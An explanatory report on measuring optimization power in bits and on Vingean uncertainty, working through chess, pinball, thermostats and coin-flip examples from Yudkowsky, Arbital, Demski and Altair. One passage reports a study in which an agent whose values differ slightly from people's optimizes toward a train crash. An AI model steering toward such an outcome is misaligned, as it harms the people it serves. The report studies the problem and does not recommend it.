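# Measuring optimization in bits, and whether it can quantify how unpredictable a smarter agent is

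## What optimization power in bits measures, and what Vingean uncertainty is

Optimization power measures how far an agent, or any other process that favours some results over others, has steered events toward results it ranks highly. It is measured in bits, and the number is higher when a result that good would have been less probable without the agent. Vingean uncertainty is the state of an observer who, facing a smarter agent, is less sure what the agent will do but more sure how things will end. Both ideas owe most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, whose story in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) shows how they connect.

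A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. At each intersection, the visitor cannot tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or drive straight on, but is confident that the car will reach the airport. The visitor would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of town and took a completely different route.

This forecast is unusual because the visitor can predict where the journey ends without predicting the route or even knowing where it starts. Forecasts usually work through the steps, as when someone computes where the planets will be next year from where they are now. A shortcut can skip the steps and still predict any of them. If a coin starts heads up and is turned over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, because a hundred is even, and the same rule gives the face at minute 37. The visitor's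 method can't fill in the middle of the journey this way. The visitor does need to know that the friend wants to get to the airport, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets. The last of these is oddly abstract, because you can know that a friend knows a city while knowing nothing about the city yourself.

### The definition, step by step

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) quantify the steering. The calculation requires an outcome space, which is the set of end states being compared, and a preference ordering, which ranks those states from worse to better without stating how much better. It also requires a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the agent's optimization. In the simplest case, the outcome space is a finite list and the baseline treats every outcome as equally likely, so the calculation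 only requires counting outcomes.

Take the outcome that came about. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, including the achieved one itself. Add up their baseline probabilities, then take minus the base-two logarithm of the total:

$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as the one achieved})$$

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the second best. Two outcomes are at least as good, so the share is 2/8, or 1/4, and the optimization power is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so the best outcome, with a share of 1/8, would have scored 3 bits, the maximum here. The worst would have scored 0, because every outcome is at least as good. A result that the baseline would match or beat one time in a million scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, which Yudkowsky rounds to 20.

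The measure uses a logarithm partly because the shares become extremely small. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla, which is made of something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a vehicle of any kind. The Corolla is optimized without being optimal, since some arrangements would make a faster and safer car. Those arrangements count among the outcomes "at least as good", but they are so few that the score is still enormous. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If an agent hits a one-in-eight target (3 bits) and, independently, a one-in-four target (2 bits), the combined target is one in 32, which is 5 bits.

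The score describes an outcome, so a lucky result earns as many bits as the same result achieved by skill. A process that picks among the eight outcomes at random will average about 1.1 bits, so a bit or two on a single occasion is weak evidence of optimization. Yudkowsky claims that a *high* score is strong evidence of an optimizer, since the score expresses how surprising the result would be without one. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the strength of the evidence also depends on what an optimizer would have achieved. If every optimizer that might have been present would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result counts *against* an optimizer, even though a random process would score that high only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, because a proper comparison weighs the probability of the observed result with an optimizer against its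 probability without one, and the score concerns only the second probability.

The person measuring must also choose the ranking and the baseline, and later writers have disputed both choices. No one can compute the figure exactly outside small, formal domains. Yudkowsky admits this and offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, much as statisticians treat exact Bayesian updating.

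### Surprise in bits

The negative logarithm of a probability is the basic quantity of information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Comparing an agent's actions with its results requires a few more tools from that theory.

Surprisal is minus the base-two logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened, where the predictor is the observer whose forecasts are being scored. If the visitor gave a left turn a probability of 1/4 and the friend turns left, the surprisal is 2 bits; if the visitor was certain of the left turn, it is 0. The probability is subjective, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, so the same turn can have a different surprisal for two predictors. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) lists the properties that single out the logarithm: information from independent events adds up, rarer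 events carry more information, and a small change in probability makes a small change in information.

Entropy is the average surprisal a predictor expects before an event. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, gives the example of drawing from a very large deck of cards with four equally common suits. Each suit has a surprisal of 2 bits, so the entropy is also 2 bits. Entropy is much lower when one outcome is very likely. An event with a 99% chance of happening has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because the surprising outcome is too rare to add much to the average.

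Now suppose that someone has removed all the black cards. A predictor who still believes in four equal suits has 2 bits of surprisal at every draw, while one who knew about the removal would have 1. The difference, 1 bit per card, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Chodrow gives it as 0.69 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms and equal to about 1.44 bits. Over a hundred draws, the predictor who believes in a full deck would have given a hundred red cards in a row a probability of around 10⁻³⁰. The measure is not symmetric. If a predictor expected only red cards and drew from an ordinary deck, the divergence would be infinite, because they had given black cards zero probability.

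Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the full deck, learning that a card is red cuts the uncertainty about its suit from 2 bits to 1, and so does learning that it is black. Colour and suit therefore have 1 bit of mutual information. Learning that the card is a seven leaves all four suits equally likely, so number and suit have no mutual information.

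The thinned deck is also a simple example of optimization power. If a dealer prefers red cards to black and is otherwise indifferent, the probability of drawing a card at least as good as a red one from the full deck is 1/2. Dealing a red card therefore represents 1 bit of optimization power, which equals the KL divergence. In general, when a baseline distribution is restricted to the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, the KL divergence of the restricted distribution from the baseline equals the optimization power.

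Some invented numbers for the airport drive show how much these quantities can differ. Suppose the route has ten intersections, and at each one the visitor thinks the three options equally likely, whatever the earlier turns were. The visitor's entropy over the turns is then log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, per intersection and 15.85 bits for the drive. If the visitor gives arrival a 99% chance, the entropy over whether the car arrives is only 0.08 bits. If a car turning at random would reach the airport one time in a thousand, arriving there represents about 10 bits of optimization power. Those 10 bits are the surprise of an imaginary observer who assumes that nobody is steering, whereas the visitor knows there is a driver and is hardly surprised by the arrival.

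### Vingean uncertainty and its limits

The friend in the car need not be any smarter than the visitor. The friend knows the streets, and that is enough to produce the pattern. Vingean uncertainty concerns a harder case, in which the agent thinks better than the predictor does, and its name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The rule that Arbital's *Vinge's Law* draws from this is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who really knew what such a character would think would have to be that smart too. (Arbital is an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI.)

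The same idea applied outside fiction is called Vinge's principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues for it with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A person who could predict every move Deep Blue would make, without a machine's help, could play those moves against anyone and would therefore play at least as well as Deep Blue. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves. By making it play better than they could, its programmers gave up the ability to predict its every move, though they still knew that it would try to win.

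Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines the resulting state of mind by two changes. As the predictor comes to think an agent more capable, the predictor becomes less confident about the agent's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. Vinge's principle supports the first change. The second depends on knowing what the agent wants and how good it is at getting it, as the airport visitor did. A predictor without that knowledge may be unable to predict either the actions or the outcome, but might still infer something about the agent's work. In the article's example, someone who finds an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for.

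The principle rules out only perfect prediction. A mediocre player might foresee most of a champion's moves, especially the forced ones, and still lose every game because of the rest. The argument doesn't establish how many bits of uncertainty must remain.

A reader of the *Vinge's Principle* article also objected that a person could, in principle, predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. The reader admits that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. But a person who could do this could also play as well as Deep Blue, so the objection doesn't refute the argument. It does show that a predictor is only "less intelligent" given some limit on time and tools.

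Vinge's principle fails in simple games. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where most adults who have played a few times know how never to lose. A superintelligence could not surprise them with an unknown winning strategy, because none exists. The principle holds only in rich domains, and richness is relative to the predictor. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich if its strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and if its known mechanics do not let us easily rule out any particular result. Its examples, from poorer to richer, include tic-tac-toe as a set of rules, chess, Go, and tic-tac-toe in the real world. The real-world version presumably ranks above Go because a physical opponent can do things that the rules never mention.

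Yudkowsky had already used the same pattern in 2008 to test when it is worth calling something an optimizer. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, calling a system an optimizer is more useful than explaining it mechanically when we can disturb the system enough to lose track of its "interim steps in detail" and still predict "a narrow final outcome". The outcome must be narrow because one that almost any process would reach is easy to predict and has an optimization power close to zero. Yudkowsky adds that a statement of what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens next by more than the statement's own length.

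### Power without intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a high score alone does not show intelligence. "Efficient" means dividing the optimization power by the resources used. Natural selection made the butterfly, which no engineer could yet build in 2008, but it took an ecosystem of millions of species and an immense amount of time, so *Optimization* describes evolution as powerful and stupid. A commenter there pointed out that if you ignore resources, the "best" algorithm is usually to try every possibility in turn. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists, such as a chess program that can only play chess. When another reader asked what separates the measure from wealth or power, which also let people achieve unlikely things, Yudkowsky replied that bits in an arbitrary domain are not intelligence.

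Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes an older definition by the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, in which intelligence is the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers like an immense search space. Bits describe the immensity but not the speed. The term "optimization power" also has a looser sense. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, uses it for an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with no baseline or measurement in bits.

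Optimization power measures only the outcome, while Vingean uncertainty is the contrast between a predictor's confidence about the outcome and its uncertainty about the actions. We can quantify this contrast by subtracting the predictor's uncertainty about the outcome from its uncertainty about the actions. We'll call the difference the predictability gap. For the invented airport drive, it is 15.85 minus 0.08, or 15.77 bits. If the route had twenty intersections instead of ten, with the same friend and the same confidence of arriving, the gap would rise to 31.62 bits, even though the friend drives no better. Can any version of this subtraction show how far an agent's abilities exceed the predictor's, and if not, what does it measure?

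## Thought experiments: which systems have predictable results and unpredictable steps

The airport drive has a large predictability gap, but so do many systems that we wouldn't call clever. Thought experiments make such systems easy to find, because we can fix what the observer knows, change one feature of the agent, and ask how the observer's forecasts should change.

### Two grandmasters, one forecast

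Suppose a weak chess player watches the champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, whom *Belief in Intelligence* calls Mr. G. The observer can only guess Kasparov's next move by looking for the strongest move they can see. They would guess Mr. G's move from the same position in the same way and get the same answer. If their guesses are the same for both players, what does it mean for them to believe that Kasparov is better?

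Yudkowsky answers that the belief is entirely about how the game ends. The observer expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov, with a resignation counting as a loss for whoever resigns. An enormous number of positions would be wins for Kasparov, and the observer can't say which will come up. But an enormous number of others are draws or wins for Mr. G, and any of those would count against the belief. The more probability the observer puts on a win for Kasparov, the stronger they think he is.

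This belief hardly changes the predictability gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kasparov makes 40 moves, that the observer has 3 bits of entropy over each move, and that draws never happen. The entropy over the actions is then 120 bits. An observer who thinks the players are equal has 1 bit of entropy over the result, so the gap is 119 bits. An observer who gives Kasparov a 90% chance has 0.47 bits, so the gap is 119.53 bits. The second observer's belief about the difference in skill adds only about half a bit. Worse, the gap would also be 119.53 bits for an observer who gave *Mr. G* the 90% chance, because entropy doesn't depend on which result is the likely one.

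### The randomized player

In every position, the observer's move forecasts are the same for both players, so the forecasts alone give neither an edge, apart from the advantage of moving first. It therefore seems odd that the observer expects Kasparov to win.

In 2008 Yudkowsky made this more precise with an imaginary opponent. For each chess position, an observer assigns a probability to every move Kasparov might make, and a computer picks its move at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky used himself as the observer and called the resulting player "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". Arbital has a version called RandomBlue, which uses someone's forecasts of Deep Blue's moves. This report calls any such machine a randomized player.

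On every turn, the observer's forecast is the same for the randomized player as for the real one, so a measure based only on the observer's uncertainty about each move can't distinguish them. But Yudkowsky, who played perhaps two games a year, expected to beat the randomized player easily and to lose badly to Kasparov. The randomized player would be much worse than Yudkowsky because it wouldn't reliably play the best move it had considered, as a person would. It would choose that move only some of the time, since its forecaster was never sure that Kasparov would play it. If 2% of the probability on each turn goes to moves that would lose outright, the randomized player has a 55% chance of making at least one of them in 40 moves.

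The forecasts may be vague without being bad. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. In a chess position with 37 legal moves, anyone can be calibrated by giving each move a probability of 1/37. A weak player can do somewhat better. Yudkowsky could tell that Kasparov was more likely to open by advancing the king's pawn than the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov would not allow checkmate on the next move. Yudkowsky was less sure that Kasparov wouldn't leave the queen open to capture, because a sacrifice might have a reason that a weak player can't see.

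Yudkowsky wrote that the randomized player would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov never would. But readers noticed that if a calibrated observer gives such moves a 2% chance, Kasparov must make them about 2% of the time. Separating how a move looks from how good it is resolves the puzzle. Kasparov does sometimes play moves that look dreadful to the observer, but mostly in positions where they are good, while the randomized player plays them equally often whether they are good or not.

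The machine's choice therefore has no link to the merits of the moves that the observer cannot see. In chess those merits follow from the rules, which the observer knows, but working them out takes far too much computation. With about 30 legal moves on each turn, a game of 40 moves a side can go in around 10¹¹⁸ ways. Arbital describes this limit as a lack of *logical omniscience*, which means that the observer doesn't know everything that follows from what they already believe. Their move forecasts imply a probability for every complete game, and so for the result, but they cannot do the sum. Their belief that Kasparov will win is separate from those forecasts. An observer who could do the sum would find that their own forecasts implied that Kasparov would play terribly, and would have to change either the forecasts or the belief about the result.

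Arbital says the situation is possible only because of this limit. That seems right for chess, where both players can see the whole board, but the airport drive doesn't depend on the limit. Even a visitor who could calculate perfectly could expect the friend to arrive and a randomized driver to get lost, yet be unable to predict the friend's turns without a map of the city.

The strength of a randomized player also depends on whose forecasts it uses. One reader imagined asking Kasparov to forecast his own moves, which ought to produce a machine that beats nearly everyone. Another suspected that any such machine would play worse because it would start one plan and then draw a move from another. A third replied that most chess programs of the time played very well without carrying a plan from move to move. If the forecasts were perfect, the machine and the original would play identically. So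 the gap in playing strength between Kasparov and a randomized Kasparov reflects the observer's ignorance as well as Kasparov's skill, and a measure based on that gap would have to separate the two.

### Which way a surprise points

According to Arbital, a player who sees Deep Blue make a move they thought unlikely should lower their expectations for the rest of the game. If RandomBlue makes the same move, they should expect to win sooner.

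Deep Blue plays the move that it estimates has the best chance of winning. Suppose it plays *z* when the observer expected *x*. The observer now knows that Deep Blue rated *z* above *x*. The better explanation is usually that *z* is stronger than the observer realized, not just that *x* is weaker, because *z* also had to beat every other move on the board, which the observer had thought unlikely. RandomBlue picks its moves with a random number generator, without comparing them, so when it plays a move that the observer had good reason to think poor, the move probably is poor.

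A surprising move can raise the estimate only if unsurprising moves lower it a little. Say the observer gives the player an 80% chance of winning, and there is a 10% chance of a surprising move that would raise this to 89%. Then an unsurprising move has to lower it to 79%, or the observer's first estimate should have been higher.

The test needs forecasts that favour some moves over others, because someone who gives all 37 moves the same probability will find every move equally surprising. The observer must also be sure of the goal, as in chess, where the rules define it. If the friend on the way to the airport takes an unlikely turn, the visitor may suppose there is a shortcut. After several turns in the wrong direction, the visitor will start to wonder whether the friend misheard the destination and become less confident of arriving. Strong players also blunder, so the estimate should rise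 only on average, and only for an observer who trusts the player's judgement above their own.

A more serious problem is that the test, as Arbital states it, is about what the observer believes. Someone who mistakes a poor player for a champion will groan at every blunder as if it were a brilliant sacrifice. To learn anything about the player, we would have to check records of real games to see whether wins followed the surprising moves.

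### Cases that imitate the pattern

Yudkowsky's readers soon found counterexamples to the rule that the airport story suggests, that unpredictable steps and a predictable result mean a strong optimizer. The first comment under *Belief in Intelligence* used pinball to ask whether gravity was "such a genius", since we can hardly calculate the ball's path off the bumpers but know that it will end up in the hole in the middle.

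Even a superintelligence could not predict the path of a pinball for much more than 12 bounces. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyses a simplified table, flat and without friction, on which the ball bounces between three round disks with a radius of 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres. Each bounce multiplies a small error in the ball's position by at least twice the gap divided by the radius, which is a factor of 5. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from starting with an error small enough to predict many more bounces. Each bounce adds at least 2.3 bits of uncertainty, so the steps of a system with no intelligence can be as unpredictable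 as those of the hardest chess game.

Other commenters gave several reasons why the pinball shouldn't count. One said that gravity has no goal, and that if anyone does, it is the machine's designer, who wants a game that attracts players. Another argued that we do predict the ball through its steps, only too quickly to notice: it goes down wherever it can, so it stops where it can't. If the hole were raised or blocked, the same reasoning would lead us to predict a different ending. The most useful reply was that the two forecasts require different information. If you know the chances of the ball going left or right at every bumper, you can prove from those alone that it will reach the bottom. Knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict the game, because you also need to know that he is trying to win. This amounts to using the randomized player as a test, since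 a ball that bounced at random with the observer's own probabilities would still end up in the hole.

Skilled pinball players pose a different problem for the plain rule, because their skill makes the steps easier to predict. Heninger describes professionals as catching the ball on the flippers, sending it up a high-scoring ramp that returns it to them, and avoiding the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. An agent that wins by removing uncertainty could therefore have a smaller predictability gap than a less skilled one.

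Another commenter proposed that nature is always optimizing, since it maximizes entropy in the physicist's sense, and gave the example of a gas expanding into a vacuum. The gas will predictably spread out, even though nobody can follow the individual molecules. The reply was that this result is too broad to count as optimization. If you are 99.9999% sure that the outcome will fall in a class that contains 99.9999% of all possible states, "you know nothing", and the result is worth only about a millionth of a bit of optimization power. By contrast, if 100 molecules, each equally likely to be in either half of a box, all turned up in the left half, the probability would be one in 2¹⁰⁰, which is 100 bits.

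Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* reaches the same conclusion about the universe as a whole. Flint calls a system "optimizing" if it tends to move from a broad range of starting states into a much smaller set of end states, even when something disturbs it on the way. The universe drifts towards states close to maximum entropy, but these make up almost all of its possible states, so the drift does not count as optimizing. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley does count, though only weakly. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom leads to the same end state if nothing goes wrong. But a barrier across the slope will stop a ball rolling on its own, whereas a capable robot will lift the ball over it. A tiny change to the robot's memory could also make it carry the ball to the top of the valley, while no change that small would redirect the ball itself.

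*The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes nearly the same distinction. An object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines, and so made it all the way down a hill, would count as behaving as if it wanted something, while a rock that simply rolls downhill does not. So to see whether a system is steering, we may have to interfere with it or wait for something else to do so.

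The simplest counterexample is an opponent who moves at random. You can't predict the moves, but you can be fairly sure that you will win, and a remarkably silly move makes you more sure. We could rule this case out by requiring that the result be good for the player, but someone could still insist that the random mover is a superb optimizer whose goal is to lose. Measuring against a baseline of random play answers that objection. If random play loses nearly every game, then a loss counts for almost no bits, even under a ranking that puts losing first.

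A commenter who knew control theory argued that the airport drive and the chess game were unremarkable, since every control system behaves this way. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people and machines are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat switches the heating on and off to maintain it. Another reader answered that this was exactly Yudkowsky's point. If so, Yudkowsky's description applies even to a device as simple as a thermostat.

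The repairs that dealt with the other cases don't work for the thermostat. A heater that came on at random, as often as the observer expects, would let the temperature wander, so the thermostat does better than its randomized copy. Its target is narrow, and it recovers from disturbances. If the room would stay within the right range on one day in four without the thermostat, and the days are independent, a year of successful control would represent 730 bits of optimization power, compared with about 10 for the airport drive.

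A thermostat lacks most of what we mean by thinking. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that it does not predict consequences, search for actions or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. A comment under *Without models* observes that a controller can work without mutual information with all of its environment, as a thermostat works without any information about whether the sun is shining. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agency, offers one way to describe the difference between thermostats and more sophisticated systems in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs one, while a control process acts in the world and gets only one path through it. A thermostat controls without selecting, but a chess program controls a game by selecting, since it searches many possible moves before making one. Demski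 doubts that search is the dividing line, though, and thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere before that point.

For Vingean uncertainty, the reason the observer can't predict the steps seems to matter more. An observer who has the thermometer readings and the thermostat's rule can predict exactly when the heater will switch on. A weak chess player can see the whole board and still can't predict Kasparov's moves. By this standard, the friend driving to the airport is closer to the thermostat, because a street map would remove most of the visitor's uncertainty.

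The pinball, the gas and the random opponent are all counterexamples to the plain rule, since none of them is a strong optimizer of any kind. The thermostat is a counterexample only if "strong" means smarter than the observer, rather than just having a high score in bits.

### Alice, Bob and an agency that vanishes

In 2022 Demski described a case in which the observer is outclassed. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her plan to achieve them at least as well as any he can think of. He can't predict what she will do, so he can narrow his expectations only by working out what would be good or bad for her goals. Demski calls this *Vingean agency*.

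Bob has little reason to keep track of Alice's beliefs separately, since he doesn't think she is wrong about anything. If he knows that she wants cheese and she turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. This is unusual, because theories of rational choice normally describe an agent by both its beliefs and its goals. *Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) treats optimization as a type of Vingean agency and adds the idea of *endorsement*. You endorse a process if you would adopt its conclusions if you knew them. A weak player can endorse Kasparov's choice of move before finding out what it is, but Kasparov would not endorse the weak player's. A comment under *Meaning & Agency* explains that endorsement has to allow for this because we could never improve if we could only endorse things that had exactly our opinions.

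If Bob becomes so much smarter than Alice that he can predict everything she does, her Vingean agency disappears, although nothing about her has changed. Demski imagines a spectrum between these two extremes, with most real agents in the middle, knowing some things that the observer doesn't and missing others. Ants have little Vingean agency for someone who understands how they find food, but that person can still save effort by taking the more naive view that ants simply find the food.

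One reader denied that this was a problem, because every abstraction becomes useless once you can compute the layer beneath it. For example, we can use the densities of gases and Archimedes' principle to predict that a helium balloon will rise. With enough computing power, we could predict this from the motions of all the molecules instead, but that wouldn't mean there is something wrong with the concept of density.

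The reply is right about usefulness, but the comparison with density fails. An observer who could track every molecule wouldn't need the balloon's density, but could still calculate it and would get the same figure as everyone else. If Bob understands Alice completely, he has no Vingean uncertainty left to calculate. Demski's own comparison with physical entropy fits better, because entropy also makes no sense without some notion of uncertainty. Entropy is a legitimate quantity because physicists state which features of a system they are tracking and which they are ignoring. A number for Vingean uncertainty would need a similar statement of what the predictor knows and how much computing they can do. Another reader made the related point that the same system can look like an agent to an observer with little computing power but not to one with plenty.

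Demski suggests that optimization power is arguably one way to formalize Vingean agency. But if the baseline doesn't depend on the observer, someone who fully understands a system can still assign it high optimization power while having no Vingean uncertainty about it. Someone who could trace Deep Blue's program by hand would have no uncertainty about its moves, but would still agree that a player moving at random would almost never beat Kasparov.

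The physicist Rovelli (2020) had already reached a similar view of agency by another route. *Agency in Physics* defines an agent as a system whose physical links we neglect in a given account. If we want to know how much a gas warms when compressed, it doesn't matter whether a person pushed a piston or wind drove the air down a mountainside. Both are agents in that account because we have left out what moved them. Human beings belong to a narrower class of agents, whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. The wind example shows that ignorance of causes is not enough for Vingean uncertainty, which also requires that we can foresee the result from a goal.

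Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no one can measure a system's agency without first making arbitrary choices, such as where the system's boundary lies and which goals count as meaningful. Almost anything fits *some* goal: we could credit a broken thermostat that always sets 20°C with the goal of setting 20°C, and a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It instead classifies systems by how they process information and reserves agency for the highest of three classes. The objection matters if we want to know how capable an agent is in itself, but it matters less for Vingean uncertainty, which is by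 definition a relation between an agent and a predictor. A measure of an agent's capability therefore can't simply stand in for a measure of Vingean uncertainty, or the reverse.

For every system in the table below, the observer finds the steps hard to predict and the result easy to predict. The systems differ in what would happen if their steps were random, how a surprising step affects the forecast, and what the observer is missing.

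| System | Expected result | Would a randomized copy do as well? | Effect of a surprising step on the forecast | What would make the steps predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov against a weak player | Kasparov wins | No | Kasparov's win looks more likely | Much greater chess ability |
| Randomized player against the same weak player | The weak player wins | Yes | The weak player's win looks more likely | The computer's random numbers |
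| Opponent who moves at random | The opponent loses | Yes | A silly move makes the loss look more likely | The source of the random choices |
| Pinball | The ball reaches the hole | Yes | Almost none | Finer measurement, for about 12 bounces |
| Gas in a box | The gas spreads out | Yes | Almost none | Data on every molecule |
| Thermostat | The room stays in range | No | Little, unless it suggests a fault | Temperature readings and the switching rule |
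| Friend driving to the airport | The car arrives | No | Little at first, then doubt about the destination | A street map |

Comparing a system with a randomized copy distinguishes Kasparov, the thermostat and the friend from everything else, but neither this comparison nor a high score in bits distinguishes Kasparov from the thermostat. To do that, a measure would have to distinguish an observer who lacks information from one who has it but can't work out what follows from it.

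## How the number depends on the ranking of outcomes

A random chess player scores almost no bits if a critic claims that it is a superb optimizer that wants to lose, because random play loses nearly every game. But if the critic claims that the player wanted the exact sequence of moves it made, and ranks that sequence first, the player's score is enormous, because random play would almost never repeat the sequence.

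*Measuring Optimization Power* poses the same problem with coins. Any string of 30 fair coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A mind that wanted exactly that string and was indifferent between all the others would score 30 bits for getting it, however random the string looks. Alex Altair, a researcher who has developed Yudkowsky's measure further, makes the general point in *Draft: Detecting optimization* that we could describe any process as optimizing strongly towards whatever state it ended in. In a continuous outcome space, where every exact state has a probability of zero, the score would be infinite.

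### Charging for the goal

Yudkowsky answers that the critic has to count the bits needed to state the goal. His answer relies on minimum message length, a form of Occam's razor that compares explanations by the length of a message that states each explanation and then gives the details it leaves open. Stating the goal has to shorten the rest of the message by more bits than the goal itself takes up. Yudkowsky calls the surplus an "epistemic profit".

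Altair's draft assigns a prior probability of 0.0001 to the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads. An efficient code uses −log₂ *P* bits to state a hypothesis of probability *P*, so stating this one takes 13.3 bits. Reporting 20 heads flip by flip would take 20 bits, so using the hypothesis saves 6.7 bits. That corresponds to odds of a little over 100 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis over a fair coin, which agrees with Altair's own calculation from Bayes' theorem. After 30 heads, the saving is 16.7 bits.

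Suppose someone claims that a mind wanted a particular random-looking string of 30 flips. We can assign the same 13.3 bits to the claim that something is fixing the flips. Specifying which string it wants takes another 30 bits, because there are 2³⁰ candidates and no reason to favour any of them. The total is 43.3 bits, compared with 30 for simply reporting the flips. More flips don't help, because each one adds a bit to both the description of the goal and the plain report. Unlike "always heads", the fitted goal also gives no forecast for flip 31.

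If describing a goal saves bits, that shows only that the outcomes have some pattern. A two-headed coin explains 30 heads as well as a mind that wants heads does. The number of bits saved also depends on the language in which we describe goals. Altair prefers to describe them as computer programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and it can be low even when people miss the pattern, as they might with flips that spell out the binary digits of pi. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that we can make a given function as probable or improbable as we like by choosing the machine. Changing machines shifts every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a record of a million flips but could easily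 exceed the 30 bits in this example. *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, a set of notes on a closely related method, also gives the choice of coding scheme as one reason for not being entirely convinced by that method.

In practice this seems a minor problem for the cases that matter most. "Win the game" is a short description in any sensible language, and within a few of Kasparov's games the bits of optimization exceed the bits needed to describe the goal. Altair also argues that an optimizer that stores its goal has to store it in some part of the world, so the goal must be much shorter than a full description of the world. Goals made up to fit a particular result are usually not that short.

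### One outcome, several scores

The penalty removes absurd rankings, but many reasonable ones remain. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) ranks the results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score 1 bit, since half of the eight possible sequences have at least two. One head scores 0.19 bits, since seven of the eight have at least one. The sequence heads, heads, tails therefore scores 1 bit for someone who wants heads, 0.19 bits for someone who wants tails, and 3 bits for someone who wants exactly that sequence.

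The choice of ranking matters more in an example from Cross and colleagues. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, so there are four possible states. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the states in which one train turns, and 0 to both trains turning, because they crash. The agent that controls the switches has the same values, except that it gives the crash a 1. If the four states are equally likely in the baseline, an agent that causes the crash achieves 2 bits of optimization by its own ranking and none by the human ranking. They prove that when the world is finite and people rate no state as perfect, an error in the agent's value for a single state can be enough for strong optimization to lead to the worst state.

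### What a bare ranking ignores

Even when everyone agrees on the ranking, it leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Altair complained about this in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). Two optimizers might achieve the same utility, with the same baseline probability of doing at least as well, when only the second missed outcomes that were vastly better. The second seems less impressive, but it gets the same score.

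In 2023 Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel extended Yudkowsky's measure from outcomes to actions and found a simple case in which the wrong action gets the higher score. An action's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each one.

Suppose there are three outcomes, equally likely in the baseline, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action makes the middle outcome certain. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. Another action gives an even chance of the worst or best outcome. The worst scores 0 bits and the best scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so this gamble averages 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher than the first action, but its expected utility is 2, compared with 3 for the first action. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational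 Choice* defines expected utility as the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.) The gamble's expected utility is also lower than the baseline's, which is 7/3, or 2.33.

Any measure that uses only the ranking has this problem. If the middle outcome had a utility of 1 instead of 3, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but the gamble would be the better choice. Such a measure must rank the two choices the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

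### Six conditions and what they leave

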